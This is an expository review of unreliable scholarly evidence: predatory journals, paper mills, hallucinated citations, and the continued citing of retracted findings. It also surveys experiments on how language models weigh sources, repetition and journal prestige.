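In 2019 Agnes Grudniewicz and colleagues published a definition of predatory journals in *Nature*, agreed by researchers, publishers and others from ten countries. Under this definition, predatory journals and publishers "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship". They typically give false or misleading information, depart from good editorial practice, lack transparency, and solicit papers aggressively and indiscriminately. The panel left out the quality of peer review because outsiders cannot easily assess it. A journal can fit the definition and still reject a bad paper, as almost one in five of the publishers on Beall's list did with Bohannon's hoax paper.

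Blacklists of journals to avoid sometimes overlap with whitelists of journals that meet a standard. In 2012, Bohannon found that 35 of the 181 publishers on Beall's blacklist also had a journal in the DOAJ, a whitelist. Michaela Strinzel and colleagues (2019) compared two blacklists with two whitelists and found 72 journals on both kinds. The blacklists mostly used criteria about business practices, while the whitelists emphasised published policies and transparency, which are easier to verify. A journal that published good policies but spammed researchers could therefore qualify for both. Neither kind of list gave much weight to how well journals review papers.

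Lists of predatory journals also depend on judgement. Beall listed whole publishers, and his critics said that criteria such as poor English were unfair to publishers outside the United States. Many journals appear on no list, often because they are new or small, so their absence is weak evidence either way.

Cenyu Shen and Bo-Christer Björk estimated that predatory journals published about 420,000 articles in 2014, up from 53,000 in 2010. Researchers rarely cite these articles. Björk and colleagues (2020) tracked a random sample of 250 articles from 2014 for five years. The articles received an average of 2.6 citations, and 56% received none. Articles in journals indexed by Scopus, a large research database, averaged 18.1 citations over the same period, and only 9% received none. But a language model can train on an article or retrieve it even if no researcher has cited it.

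In 2025 Han Zhuang, Lizhen Liang and Daniel Acuña used machine learning to screen 15,191 open-access journals by their websites and publication records. The program flagged 1,437 as questionable. The team estimated that 345 of these were probably legitimate and that the program missed another 1,782 questionable journals. These estimates imply that about 76% of the flagged journals were questionable, which makes a flag a good reason to look more closely at a journal. But the program caught only 38% of the questionable journals. The estimates also imply that about 19% of all the journals were questionable, compared with 13% of those without a flag, so the lack of a flag is only slightly reassuring. Mistakes often involved discontinued journals, book series and small societies with basic websites.

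### Fabricated papers in reputable venues

Avoiding predatory journals does not keep out fabricated papers, because paper mills also place them in established journals. A customer pays to be named as an author, and the mill supplies the manuscript and often arranges its acceptance. It may suggest reviewers who are really its own staff, bribe an editor, or get an associate appointed to edit a special issue.

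In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (*PNAS*, 2025), Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated that the number of suspected paper mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all articles. At *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each article, they found that 45 editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted. An article they handled was about 33 times as likely to be retracted as one handled by anyone else. Yet *PLOS ONE* was also the only journal to question the ethics of Bohannon's fake study, which it rejected, so a journal can have careful reviewers and still have a few editors who let bad papers through.

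The study also described brokers who switch to other journals when a database drops one of theirs, and estimated that publishers will eventually retract only about a quarter of suspected paper mill articles. That would make d 0.25 in the earlier formula for a clean retraction record, so the lack of a retraction notice would multiply the odds that a paper is genuine by only 1.3.

Some fabricated papers contain visible clues. To avoid plagiarism checks, their writers run copied text through software that replaces words with synonyms, which produces what researchers call tortured phrases, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*, by Cabanac and his co-authors, describes a program that searches 130 million papers for such clues. The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* reports nearly 19,000 papers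 with at least five tortured phrases each, or about 1.5 in every 10,000. The true rate of fabrication is probably higher, since newer language models can reword text without leaving such clues.

Many of these papers are in well-known venues. IRIT's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles* (2026) lists 8,815 from IEEE, a large engineering society (46% retracted), 5,515 from Springer Nature (25%) and 2,965 from Elsevier (44%). *AIP Conference Proceedings*, a physics series, had published 971, of which eight had been retracted. A reviewer who read the papers with any care should have asked about the odd wording, even though it does not prove fraud.

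Fraudsters hijack a journal by copying its title and registration number onto a fake website, or by buying its expired web address, and then charge authors to publish there without review. Anna Abalkina found that 67 hijacked journals had entered Scopus since 2013, some by having their articles indexed under the real journal's name. A model could therefore retrieve an article listed under a respectable journal whose editors never saw it.

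### AI-written papers that passed review

In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper, which reported that a training method had failed to help, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. These were high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew the paper as planned. Workshops are much less selective than main conferences, and Sakana's staff had chosen which three papers to submit. They also found mistakes in the accepted paper, including a wrong citation.

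Later that year another company, Intology, announced that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics had accepted a paper by Intology's system Zochi. That conference accepts roughly a fifth of submissions, so this was a harder test, although people had prepared the figures and corrected the formatting. Neither company ran a controlled comparison with papers written by people. The proofs about 3SUM and shortest paths show that AI authorship alone is no reason to reject a claim.

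Invented references are more worrying, because they suggest that nobody checked the text. Naddaf and Quill, in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (2026), report an analysis by *Nature* suggesting that tens of thousands of 2025 publications may contain invalid AI-generated references. R&D World, a trade magazine, describes another study that found 2,810 papers with at least one fabricated reference, including 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews. Journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of these papers, none of them because of the references. A paper with a false reference may still report real results, but reviewers could have found the problem by looking the reference up.

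Search engines can make such papers look more respectable. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* found that Google Scholar lists questionable AI-generated papers alongside properly reviewed research. A system that treats a listing there as a sign of quality would accept both.

### What an acceptance is worth

Hijacked journals accept any paper for a fee, so the likelihood ratio for an acceptance is 1. For publishers like those on Beall's list, the ratio is at most 1.2, so acceptance would raise a paper's chance of being sound from 10% to at most 12%. For the DOAJ journals in Bohannon's test, acceptance would raise it from 10% to at most 20%. The DOAJ has since tightened its rules, so its current journals may do better.

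Acceptance at a selective conference such as NeurIPS is moderate evidence that other specialists would find the paper good or interesting, but nobody has measured how much it raises the chance that the paper is correct. Nobody has measured this for leading journals either, since nobody has tested them on a large scale with planted papers alongside sound ones. A low acceptance rate does not show how well a journal separates sound papers from flawed ones. If a journal accepted 5% of its submissions by lottery, acceptance would be no evidence of correctness (a likelihood ratio of 1). If it accepted 10% of sound papers and 2% of flawed ones, the ratio would be 5.

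Preprint servers usually check only that a paper looks like research and breaks no basic rules, so being posted on one barely raises the odds that a paper's findings are correct. It should not count against the paper either, because many researchers post good work there before sending it to a journal.

The ratio also depends on the kind of flaw. A competent reviewer can notice a missing control group or a conclusion that contradicts the graph, but invented data can look exactly like real data in a manuscript. For invented data, the ratio is probably close to 1 even at the best journals, unless someone there examines the data file.

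## How refuted findings go on being cited

A retraction or a failed replication helps only the readers who hear about it. Many people learn of an old finding from a later paper that cites it, and they may not learn of the problem unless that paper mentions it. Researchers have studied this by collecting papers that cite a discredited finding and checking how each one describes the finding.

### Citations after a retraction

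Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, tracked citations to 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They extracted every sentence that cited a retracted paper from the citing papers whose full text was freely available. They counted a citation as coming after the retraction only if it appeared in a later calendar year, because some authors would have submitted their manuscripts before the retraction notice came out. Only 722 (5.4%) of the 13,252 sentences containing post-retraction citations acknowledged the retraction.

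The count was fairly generous to authors. A program searched for words such as "retracted" within five sentences of each mention of the retracted paper, and for a reference to the retraction notice, and the researchers checked the results by hand. If an author acknowledged the retraction once, the researchers counted every mention of the paper in that article as an acknowledgment.

Authors acknowledge retractions more often when the retracted paper is notorious. Hsiao and Schneider list earlier studies, including one on Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet* that linked the MMR vaccine to autism. The journal retracted the paper in full in 2010, and 72% of citations to it from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged the retraction. For 54 retracted papers on medical imaging, the figure was 1%.

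A retracted finding can also spread without a citation. In one case, researchers examined 35 papers that described a retracted paper's methods or results after its retraction, and then 161 papers that cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, so software that checked their reference lists for retracted papers would have missed the problem.

Chatbots can send new readers to retracted work. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) examined a paper on soy labels and taste by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell food researcher whose work was discredited after duplicated text and data problems came to light. The journal retracted the paper in April 2017, and 19 of its 94 citations came after that. When McIntosh and Agrawal asked for trustworthy research on the subject, ChatGPT called the paper peer-reviewed and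 the most directly relevant study, and did not mention the retraction. It also recommended an immunology paper that another journal had retracted in 2024 for falsified data. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but citation counts would not include the readers a chatbot sends to such papers.

### Retracted papers in Wikipedia

Wikipedia's handling of retractions matters because search engines and language models rely on it heavily. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 cases of an English Wikipedia article citing a retracted paper. Editors had added 608 of these citations before the retraction and another 237 after it without a warning in the text. They later removed 464 of these 845 and added a warning to 103, but 278 (33%) remained uncorrected in October 2024.

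The median time to correct an article that cited a retracted paper was 3.7 years, counted from the retraction or the citation, whichever came later. The median was under eight months in the physical sciences but about five years in the health sciences, where a reader is more likely to act on a false claim.

Shi and colleagues did not count a warning in the reference list as a correction, because many readers never look there. A program called RetractionBot adds such warnings, and editors corrected citations at 2.3 times the usual rate after the bot flagged them.

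Editors were slower to correct citations to highly cited papers. Shi and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. If so, a paper's academic reputation can protect it from challenge even after its journal has withdrawn it.

### Claims that later studies contradicted

An honest paper can turn out to be wrong, and journals don't normally retract papers for that. Readers then depend even more on later authors. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, followed two observational studies from 1993 that had linked vitamin E supplements to a roughly 40% lower risk of heart disease. In 2000 a large randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit. They read samples of the papers that cited the 1993 studies, with 53 to 56 usable papers for each year:

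| Year of citing paper | Favourable to vitamin E | Undecided | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Among the papers from 2001 and 2005, 23% of those that also cited HOPE favoured vitamin E, compared with 74% of those that did not cite it. Some authors knew about the contrary trials but argued that the trials had, for example, used the wrong form of the vitamin or started treatment too late. Such objections may sometimes be right, but people could use them to defend almost any failed treatment.

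Papers in specialist journals were also more likely to favour vitamin E (96 of 140) than those in general medical journals (5 of 25). Impact factor was no longer a useful predictor once Tatsioni and colleagues accounted for the type of journal, the year and whether the paper cited HOPE.

These percentages probably overstate how many doctors still believed in vitamin E. People who cited the 1993 studies were probably more sympathetic to them than average, and many researchers had stopped citing them. By 2006 their annual citations had fallen to 20% of the peak, while other papers from the same journal and year still received 55% as many as in 1997. Guidelines did not recommend the supplements either, so someone who consulted them would have got a much better answer than someone who counted the papers citing the original studies.

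Old claims can survive because authors never mention the evidence against them. Between 1994 and 1996, trials contradicted the claim that beta-carotene prevents cancer. In 2006, 10 of 16 papers citing the most prominent review in its favour still supported the claim, and nine of those 10 cited none of the contradicting trials. The sample is small, but the trials had been available for a decade.

Failed replications also have little effect on citations. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), von Hippel tracked citations of 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose replication results were published in 2015. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced later citations by only 5% to 9%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original study also cited its replication.

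*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) is somewhat more encouraging. It estimates that citations declined by an average of 14% over 14 years in a sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate. A failed replication should reduce belief in a finding by much more than that. In the earlier example, belief fell from 50% to 17%. Authors can cite a paper to criticise it, but that can't explain much of the difference if so few mention the replication.

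### Whether unreliable findings attract more citations

In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported that findings that fail to replicate receive more citations than those that do replicate. According to Times Higher Education, the difference was 16 citations a year across 80 replication studies, and it persisted after the failures became public. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* reports their explanation that reviewers may apply lower standards to interesting results.

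Carol Ting criticised the analysis in *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog. She objected to sorting papers into two groups by whether a single replication reached statistical significance, since a replication can miss a real effect. Gelman agreed. One reader pointed out that nonreplicable papers could be cited more even if reviewers are careful, because surprising results are more interesting and more likely to be flukes.

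Another reader suspected that replicators had chosen studies that were famous or that they expected to fail. Choosing this way would more likely hide the pattern than create it, because if a study could enter the sample by being either famous or doubtful, the famous ones would tend to be less doubtful than the rest.

Dougherty and Horne found evidence against any relation between citations and replication, which is a stronger reason for caution. So it is still unclear whether unreliable findings attract more citations. But neither result is a reason to trust a finding more because it is often cited.

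Press coverage of the study introduced errors that were not in the original paper. The university's press release said that papers that fail to replicate are cited "153 times more", but Gelman noticed that the actual difference was about 153 citations in total. Times Higher Education reported a gap of 38 to 44 citations a year for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, apparently by mistaking the journals' impact factors for the gap. A language model trained on this coverage would have had these false figures in its training data.

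### How citation made a belief look established

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the spread of a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. At least 200 articles had described this as likely or established. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 papers that discussed the claim up to October 2007 and mapped the 675 citations in their passages about it.

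The experimental evidence was weak. Four frequently cited papers supported the claim, but all came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

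Authors then cited this evidence selectively. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten experimental papers, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. The laboratory that produced the supportive papers had also produced two of the critical ones. Its researchers left one of those two uncited in their own papers, although they cited other experimental papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

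Some authors cited contrary evidence as if it supported the claim. Three later papers cited one of the critical papers as confirmation, although it had reported none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

Review articles spread the claim further without adding data. Greenberg traced the chains of citations from paper to paper and found that 95% of them passed through four reviews by the same research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical experiments, and most authors did not cite them.

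Finally, as papers repeated a hypothesis, they began to state it as fact. One of the original papers had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it as saying that the deposits come first. Of 37 citations given for some version of this idea, nine were to papers that did not discuss the timing. Greenberg found similar distortions in eight of the nine government-funded grant proposals he obtained.

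To see how much selective citation mattered, he simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim also cited the critical evidence available to them. He then ranked the papers with the kind of algorithm search engines use to find authoritative web pages. Five of the six critical papers ranked among the authorities in the simulated network, compared with none in the real one.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim he studied was true, and because he studied only one claim, which he chose himself, his study can't show how common such distortions are. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs. The researchers often cited one another, but a paper questioning whether the operation works received only two citations.

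### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, and some researchers put them in papers without checking. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 111 million references from three preprint servers and a collection of biomedical journal papers. They searched large databases and Google Scholar for each cited title. Real references can also fail to match, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team used the failure rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline and attributed any later increase to invented references.

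By August 2025, invented references accounted for about 0.27% of all references in the biomedical journal papers and 1.91% of those on SSRN, a preprint server used mainly in the social sciences. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. Their method can't identify individual fakes with certainty, and other changes in how people cite could explain some of the rise. But the rates were higher in papers that showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, so invented references are the most likely main cause of the rise.

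Zhao and colleagues followed preprints that contained invented references into journals and found that 85% of those references were still in the published versions. Among biomedical journals, the top tenth by impact had noticeably fewer invented references, and the bottom tenth had more. Between these extremes, a journal's impact did not reliably predict how many it had.

Invented references are still too rare to change most citation counts much, and a reference to a paper that does not exist adds nothing to a real paper's total. Their effect on researchers' reputations may be larger. Real researchers credited with invented papers had 58% more citations than those credited in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent researchers, though the evidence is only suggestive. If authors let models choose their references, a high citation count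 could partly reflect the models' tendency to pick famous names instead of independent judgements by people who had read the work.

Citations no longer even prove that a paper exists. Google Scholar lists some nonexistent works because other papers cite them, so an author who checks only for a listing there could mistake an invented reference for a real one. Developers often train new models on the same collections of papers, and those models may learn the invented references too.

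### Why repetition overstates the evidence

The citation figures for Wansink's soy paper, which received 75 citations before its retraction and 19 afterwards, can illustrate how these habits can affect a model's training text. Suppose the paper and each article citing it contain one sentence repeating the finding, except that authors who know about the retraction report that instead. The journal's notice adds one sentence about the retraction.

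| Later authors who mention the retraction | Sentences repeating the finding | Sentences reporting the retraction | Share repeating the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in biomedicine generally | 94 | 2 | 98% |
| 72%, as for Wakefield's paper | 81 | 15 | 84% |
| 100% | 76 | 20 | 79% |

Even if every later author mentioned the retraction, almost four-fifths of the sentences would still repeat the finding, because the 75 earlier articles do not change. A model that learned only the proportions in this text would repeat the finding between 79% and 98% of the time, even though the retracted paper is no longer evidence for it.

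In real training text, news articles about Wansink's downfall would add many more warnings, but most retracted papers never make the news. A model will therefore probably know about famous retractions and miss obscure ones.

Counting papers to measure consensus can fail in the same way. In Greenberg's network, 97% of the citations that took a side supported the claim about beta amyloid. Of the ten experimental papers on the claim, four supported it and six did not.

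## Controlled experiments on how models weigh sources

A language model might repeat a refuted claim because a famous journal published it or because the claim appears often. The two usually go together in ordinary text. Researchers can separate them with a source swap, in which they give a model the same content more than once, change only the named source, and measure how much the answer changes.

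Models often favour an option because of its position, so researchers show each pair in both orders. If the claims concern real facts, a model may also ignore the sources and answer from what it learned in training. One way to prevent this is to use invented claims.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth. This gave them 7,440 pairs of contradictory but equally plausible descriptions. The model saw each pair as two tables, followed by a question with two possible answers, A and B. It answered once with no sources named and once with a source on each table:

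source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 55% over answer B without sources, and 80% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 25 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes the effect of any tendency to choose A for other reasons, such as a more ordinary-looking date. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over all the pairs.

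The sources were fictional too, so the models could not rely on the reputation of a real newspaper or agency. Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. When both tables had sources, the models generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's academic title made only a small difference.

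The two tables contained no evidence of which was right. When Schuster and colleagues added an option to say that the question could not be answered, most models still usually chose A or B.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the preference shown in the models' answers, but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. Asking a model what it thinks of a journal is therefore an unreliable way to find out how much the journal's name affects its answers.

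### Two copies or two sources

The next experiment set a government agency, the most favoured source, against social media users, the least favoured. The agency's table always appeared once. Schuster and colleagues varied the number of copies of the users' table and the number of users named, and compared the results with those for one user and one copy.

| Social media side | Copies | Users named | Average change in preference (points) |
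|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| One user, with the table repeated | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |
| Two users named on a single copy | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |

All the models favoured the government version when the social media version appeared once, even though two users agreed against the government, but switched when the social media version appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. The second copy made a difference of about 28 to 30 points, and the second user only about 4 to 6. If the models had been responding to agreement, naming a second user would have had a large effect and repeating one user's table would have had none.

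This is repetition bias, because a second copy from the same user adds no evidence. A retrieval system could easily create the same situation by fetching five news sites that reprinted one press release.

The effect of repetition varies between models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) placed repeated posts in a simulated social media feed and found four patterns. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rated repeated posts higher on every quality, including truth. Repetition did not change another model's ratings of truth, but made it slightly sceptical of repeated content. These results are compatible with those of Schuster and colleagues because the models rated posts instead of choosing between contradictory ones. A developer would still have to test each model.

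### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the bias, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, worked better. They used two versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. One version, the teacher, stayed fixed. The other, the student, learned to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the teacher gave when it appeared once. Training lowered

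L = 0.2 × D(teacher, one copy ‖ student, one copy) + 0.8 × D(teacher, one copy ‖ student, repeated copy)

where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's existing preferences among sources, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table is repeated.

Schuster and colleagues combined the training with an instruction to consider credibility. The training examples involved only newspapers and individual people, while the test used government agencies and social media users. When a government agency competed with a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. Against social media users, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

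The student learns the teacher's ranking of sources, including any mistakes in it. Independent agreement had little effect on the model before training, and the training doesn't teach the model to give it more weight. The repeated tables were also identical, whereas real websites reword the press releases they copy. Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the method would work on reworded copies.

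### Choosing papers by journal

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested how the names of real publication venues affect the recommendations of 12 models. They chose ten leading venues in each of five research categories, attached the names to papers with the same content, and asked the models to recommend one paper for a seminar. The models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. They also favoured ACL, a computational linguistics conference, for papers in that field and CVPR, a computer vision conference, for papers on vision.

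These models therefore consider a venue's speciality as well as its fame, which is sensible, since a medical journal's editors are unlikely to be good judges of computer vision research. There were odd exceptions. For papers on computational linguistics, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above WMT, a machine translation conference. *PNAS* and *Nature Human Behaviour* ranked highly in every field.

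Khan and colleagues then replaced the venues' names with their h5-indexes. Models consistently favoured the higher number but used other credentials erratically. For example, they treated a news outlet differently depending on whether its age was given in years or as a founding date. Preferring a higher h5-index isn't necessarily good, though, because the index favours large venues and citations don't seem to predict replication.

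Telling a model to ignore the source may not help much. Khan and colleagues gave models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Instructing the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes increased it. The researchers did not test this instruction with journals, where its effect might differ.

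Most of the models in that study were small, and they chose from papers that the researchers had prepared. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on real web searches for products, hotels and research papers. They paired search results that met the same requirements, then swapped the web addresses and source names while keeping the titles and content the same. In searches for research papers, models chose a result 8.8 to 21.4 percentage points more often when it displayed a source they preferred.

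These effects are modest. If GPT-5.6-Luna always chose one of the two results, its 14.1-point effect is a split of about 57 to 43, or odds of 1.3 to 1. On the same assumption, the odds for Llama 4 Maverick, which had the largest effect, would be about 1.5 to 1. Both are below the very uncertain factor of 1.7 that the replication projects suggested for *Nature* and *Science*, so a preference of this size could be a reasonable tiebreaker between otherwise equal papers. However, the sources were websites such as ScienceDirect, which hosts many journals, so the experiment does not measure preferences between journals.

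A preference is more harmful when it makes a model choose a worse result. Song and colleagues also compared results that differed by one requirement, across all three kinds of search. When the worse result came from a preferred source and the better one from a source the model avoided, the model chose the worse one about 68% of the time. It did so 19% of the time when both sources were neutral, and 2% of the time when the sources were reversed. The results could also differ in other ways, so the source's name may not explain the whole gap.

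Training can create such preferences. Song and colleagues invented pairs of online shops and trained small models to choose the better of two products. If one shop's label was on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the model learned to treat the label as a sign of quality and later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. If the label was on the better product half the time, the model showed no preference.

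Such a shortcut is useful when other information is missing, but Yudkowsky's argument about authority implies that better information should override it. Song and colleagues found that this happens only partly. For product requests that specified a price, they added the same suitable price to two descriptions that had omitted it. All five models then chose the preferred retailer less often, by 2.8 to 28.3 points, but Qwen3.5-27B still chose it more than 93% of the time.

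### Scoring researchers by where they publish

Developers also use models to evaluate people, and a journal's name can affect those evaluations strongly. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models to score candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, including applications for scholarships, research jobs and business loans. The candidates had the same qualifications except for their university and the journal that had published their work:

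| University | Published in *Nature* | Published in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning* |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.97 | 6.23 |
| University of Guayaquil, Ecuador | 7.82 | 5.69 |

On average, *Nature* added 1.94 points and MIT added 0.34, so the journal had 5.7 times the effect of the university. The journal's effect ranged from 0.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 2.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The ratio of 5.7 depends heavily on the choice of journals, since *Nature* was compared with a little-known specialist journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. Two journals closer in standing would have produced a smaller ratio. The second journal's title also names an unusual subject, and the models may have given candidates lower scores for working on it. Publishing in *Nature* is also an achievement that a hiring committee might reasonably reward, so a high score for the candidate does not mean that the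 model would treat the paper's claims as true.

A university's name had a small effect on how a model reviewed manuscripts. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from *PNAS*. They replaced the real authors with invented ones at either Harvard and Stanford or two much less prestigious universities. The model could initially identify who had written six of the papers, so the researchers changed the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. They collected 402,500 responses.

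The model scored papers from the less prestigious universities about 1.0% lower as editor and 0.6% lower as reviewer, and its rate of recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. These differences are slight, but all ten papers were already good enough for a leading journal, and Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on borderline papers. They did not ask people to review the same papers, so they cannot say whether the model is more biased than human reviewers, who also favoured famous institutions in the WSDM experiment.

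### False claims in clinical notes

The form of a document can make a claim seem authoritative even without a journal's name. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, they gave 20 models a total of 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, instead reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

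The false claims appeared in three kinds of text. For the first, the researchers inserted a single bad recommendation into real hospital discharge notes. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) cites a note that told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The second was health myths from social media. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes the third as 300 scenarios approved by clinicians. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false claims more often in discharge notes than in social media conversations.

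The notes and the social media posts differed in their claims as well as their source. Training data may include many debunkings of a popular health myth, but it is unlikely to include a correction of a recommendation that researchers had just invented. A better test of authority, in *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, added different kinds of faulty argument to the claims. Most of these made the models less likely to accept a claim, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to. So authority probably explains at least part of the difference between the notes and the posts.

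*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a small pilot study, tested AI systems that had already given an answer about a medical image. In one group of cases, 77% changed to the false answer when the prompt attributed it to a person, compared with 8% when it arrived as the output of a software tool. The false claim was the same in both versions, but the format differed as well as the source, so either could have caused the change. A test of journals would have to keep the format the same, for example by not comparing a formatted journal abstract with a plain-text blog post.

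### One dissenter against a group

In 2024 Alexander Wan and colleagues found that when web pages conflicted, models' choices between them depended mainly on how relevant each page was to the question. Signs of scientific care, such as references, had little effect. The study compared kinds of evidence and did not test named sources. The source-swap experiments have since shown that a source's name also affects which one models favor, and newer models have begun to respond strongly to descriptions of scientific method.

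Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. They wrote workplace conversations in which four sources estimated a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps or how common a disease is. In the most relevant version, one source disagreed with the other three. The model then gave its own estimate, and Pradhan and Goley calculated

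preference for the dissenter = (model's estimate − average of the others) ÷ (dissenter's estimate − average of the others)

The result is 0 if the model's estimate matches the group's average and 1 if it matches the dissenter's figure. For example, if the group's average is 82% and the dissenter's figure is 49%, an estimate of 60% gives 0.67.

A dissenter who gave no reasons had almost no influence. When the dissenter described a plausible method and gave valid statistics, its influence rose to 0.68 for Opus 4.5, 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for Qwen 32B. With impossible statistics, its influence was still 0.67, 0.48 and 0.24. In one example, the dissenter reported customer retention from data on 2,400 customers with a 95% interval 0.06 percentage points wide, when the correct interval would have been about 3.5 points wide.

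The models could often recognise such errors. When Pradhan and Goley asked Opus 4.5 to review the retention claim in isolation, it identified the impossible interval every time. In the group conversation, it questioned the interval in only 15% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those it still endorsed the source.

Asking the models to check the statistics had mixed results. Opus 4.5's preference for the dissenter fell by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible but by only 0.05 when they were valid. For some of the other models, the request made little difference or reduced trust in valid and impossible statistics by similar amounts. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the request made the models sceptical of everything instead of more discerning, which is too negative for Opus 4.5.

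This experiment resembles a contest between a single paper and a consensus, and the result is worrying. A confident account of a method moved Opus 4.5 two-thirds of the way towards the lone dissenter, whether or not the numbers made sense. However, three people in a workplace conversation are much weaker evidence than a scientific consensus, and a reader might reasonably trust the one source with proper data. The experiment also didn't test the effect of publication venue, since none of the sources cited a journal.

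*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three small models on questions with a scientific consensus, covering climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. It varied how sceptical the user sounded, but not the source of a claim. On climate change, Llama-3.1-8B asserted the consensus about three times as strongly to the most sceptical users as to neutral ones, while Mistral-7B's answers hardly changed.

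More capable models also have trouble judging how much a single result should count. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol biological hypotheses with up to 16 related experimental results. The models were fairly good at ranking the hypotheses, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time.

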